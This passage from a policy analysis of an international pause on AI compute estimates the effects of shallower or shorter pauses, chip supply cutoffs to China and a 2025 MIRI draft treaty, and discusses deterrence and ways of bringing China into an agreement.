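If those forecasts are right, the decisive period will come before China can make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, but also before the lock is ready. A pause in those years would depend on government orders, and governments would have to agree on them in advance, because an intelligence explosion that took only months would leave little time to negotiate.

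If automated research arrived in the early 2030s instead, the module could be in most of the world's chips. But by then, under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions, China might be making 12 to 18 million H100e a year. China's share would still be small if other countries kept growing rapidly, but its output would be enough for very large training runs, which would use much better algorithms than today's.

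### Shallower and shorter pauses

Participants worried about losing their lead could cut less. To have twice as much compute as China after two years, they would need to keep about 13 million H100e running, so they could cut by at most 74%. The world total would initially fall by 69%, to around 16 million H100e. That is only slightly below the level of a year earlier, when American laboratories trained very capable models. A cut this shallow would not slow AI much without a separate ban on large training runs.

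A shorter pause would protect the lead without giving up as much of the cut in compute. The best Chinese models are six to eight months behind, so a six-month pause would probably end before any of them passed the frontier, and China would add fewer than half a million H100 equivalents during it. Six months is enough to investigate a dangerous model or repair security holes the model had found, but it is much less than the one to two years Buterin wanted for preparing society.

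Governments could also decide in advance what would end the pause, such as evidence that China had assembled a cluster above a certain size. They could notice a very large cluster without access to Chinese sites. Outside researchers have already estimated the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger. Algorithmic progress would be harder to detect because a breakthrough might not require a new building.

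### Tighter supply controls

If a two-year pause and a complete cutoff of foreign parts and servicing to China began at the same time, the cutoff would add very little to the reduction in world compute. With a 99% cut outside China, world compute would be down by 89–91% after two years, instead of 87–89% without the cutoff.

If the cutoff stopped every advanced Chinese production line by the end of 2027 and none restarted, China would have only about 4 to 5 million H100e at the end of 2031, and the pause would still cut world compute by 90–92%. Without the cutoff, the reduction would fall to 51–68%. The higher figure assumes that the cutoff works as well as its supporters hope and that China fails to replace the missing machines, and such a failure becomes less likely each year.

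China would have more to lose than the United States from a general break in the chip trade. It is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks, according to Epoch AI. But US chipmakers depend on China too. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to them originate there.

### The 2025 draft agreement and deterrence

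In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, published a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below today's frontier. The Chinese model Kimi K3 took about 24 times as many. Countries would move every cluster of more than 16 H100e into declared sites, where inspectors could check its use. Unlike Buterin's pause, the treaty would let most chips keep running existing models. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because Scher and colleagues expect such research to undermine any fixed limit on training.

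The draft is strict with countries that do not join:

- Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence without supervision.
- Article VI presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. Members must also halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors cannot monitor.
- Article XII allows members to sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, including in countries outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence.

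Scher and colleagues wrote these rules for an agreement that includes China. They make the United States and China the first two members of the governing council, and say that no agreement would be viable without both. If China stayed out, the trade rules would restrict it less than almost any other country, because it already makes its own AI chips. The production rules bind only members, so SMIC and CXMT could keep making chips.

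The remaining option is to threaten force. China could not easily hide or move a cluster large enough for frontier training, so the cluster would be vulnerable to sabotage or attack. The threat alone might discourage China from concentrating its chips, which would reduce the size of its largest training run. But China has nuclear weapons, and an attack on its data centers could start a war. Under the draft, members would promise not to treat such attacks as acts of aggression, a promise China would not have made. China could also spread most of its chips across many smaller sites, where an attack would do less damage, and still use them for automated research.

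### Bringing China in

If China joined the pause and also switched off 99% of its compute, about 530,000 H100e would keep running worldwide instead of 4 million, and the 99% target would become possible.

An agreement would be valuable even if China did not accept the full cut. If China kept its 3.5 million H100e but stopped adding to them, and other countries cut their compute by 99%, the world total would stay down by at least 92% for five years. That is at least as deep a cut as a completely successful supply cutoff would achieve, and it would avoid the retaliation. Inspectors would need to watch a few processor and memory factories, which are much easier to count than chips. The other countries might consider the deal unfair, since China would keep nearly all of the running compute. As a compromise, China could also shut down its largest clusters or agree not to use them for training.

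China's public statements leave room for talks but do not commit it to a ceiling on training, chips or computing power. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks the following month. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025, China proposed a new international organization for cooperation on AI.

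The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive blocs and the disruption of AI supply chains. Chinese leaders would probably see a pause that began with tighter export controls as another attempt to hold China back. They would be more likely to accept an offer of equal terms. Scher and colleagues would give both China and the United States a veto over the council's decisions, but the United States could use its veto to keep blocking sales of chipmaking machines to China even after China joined.
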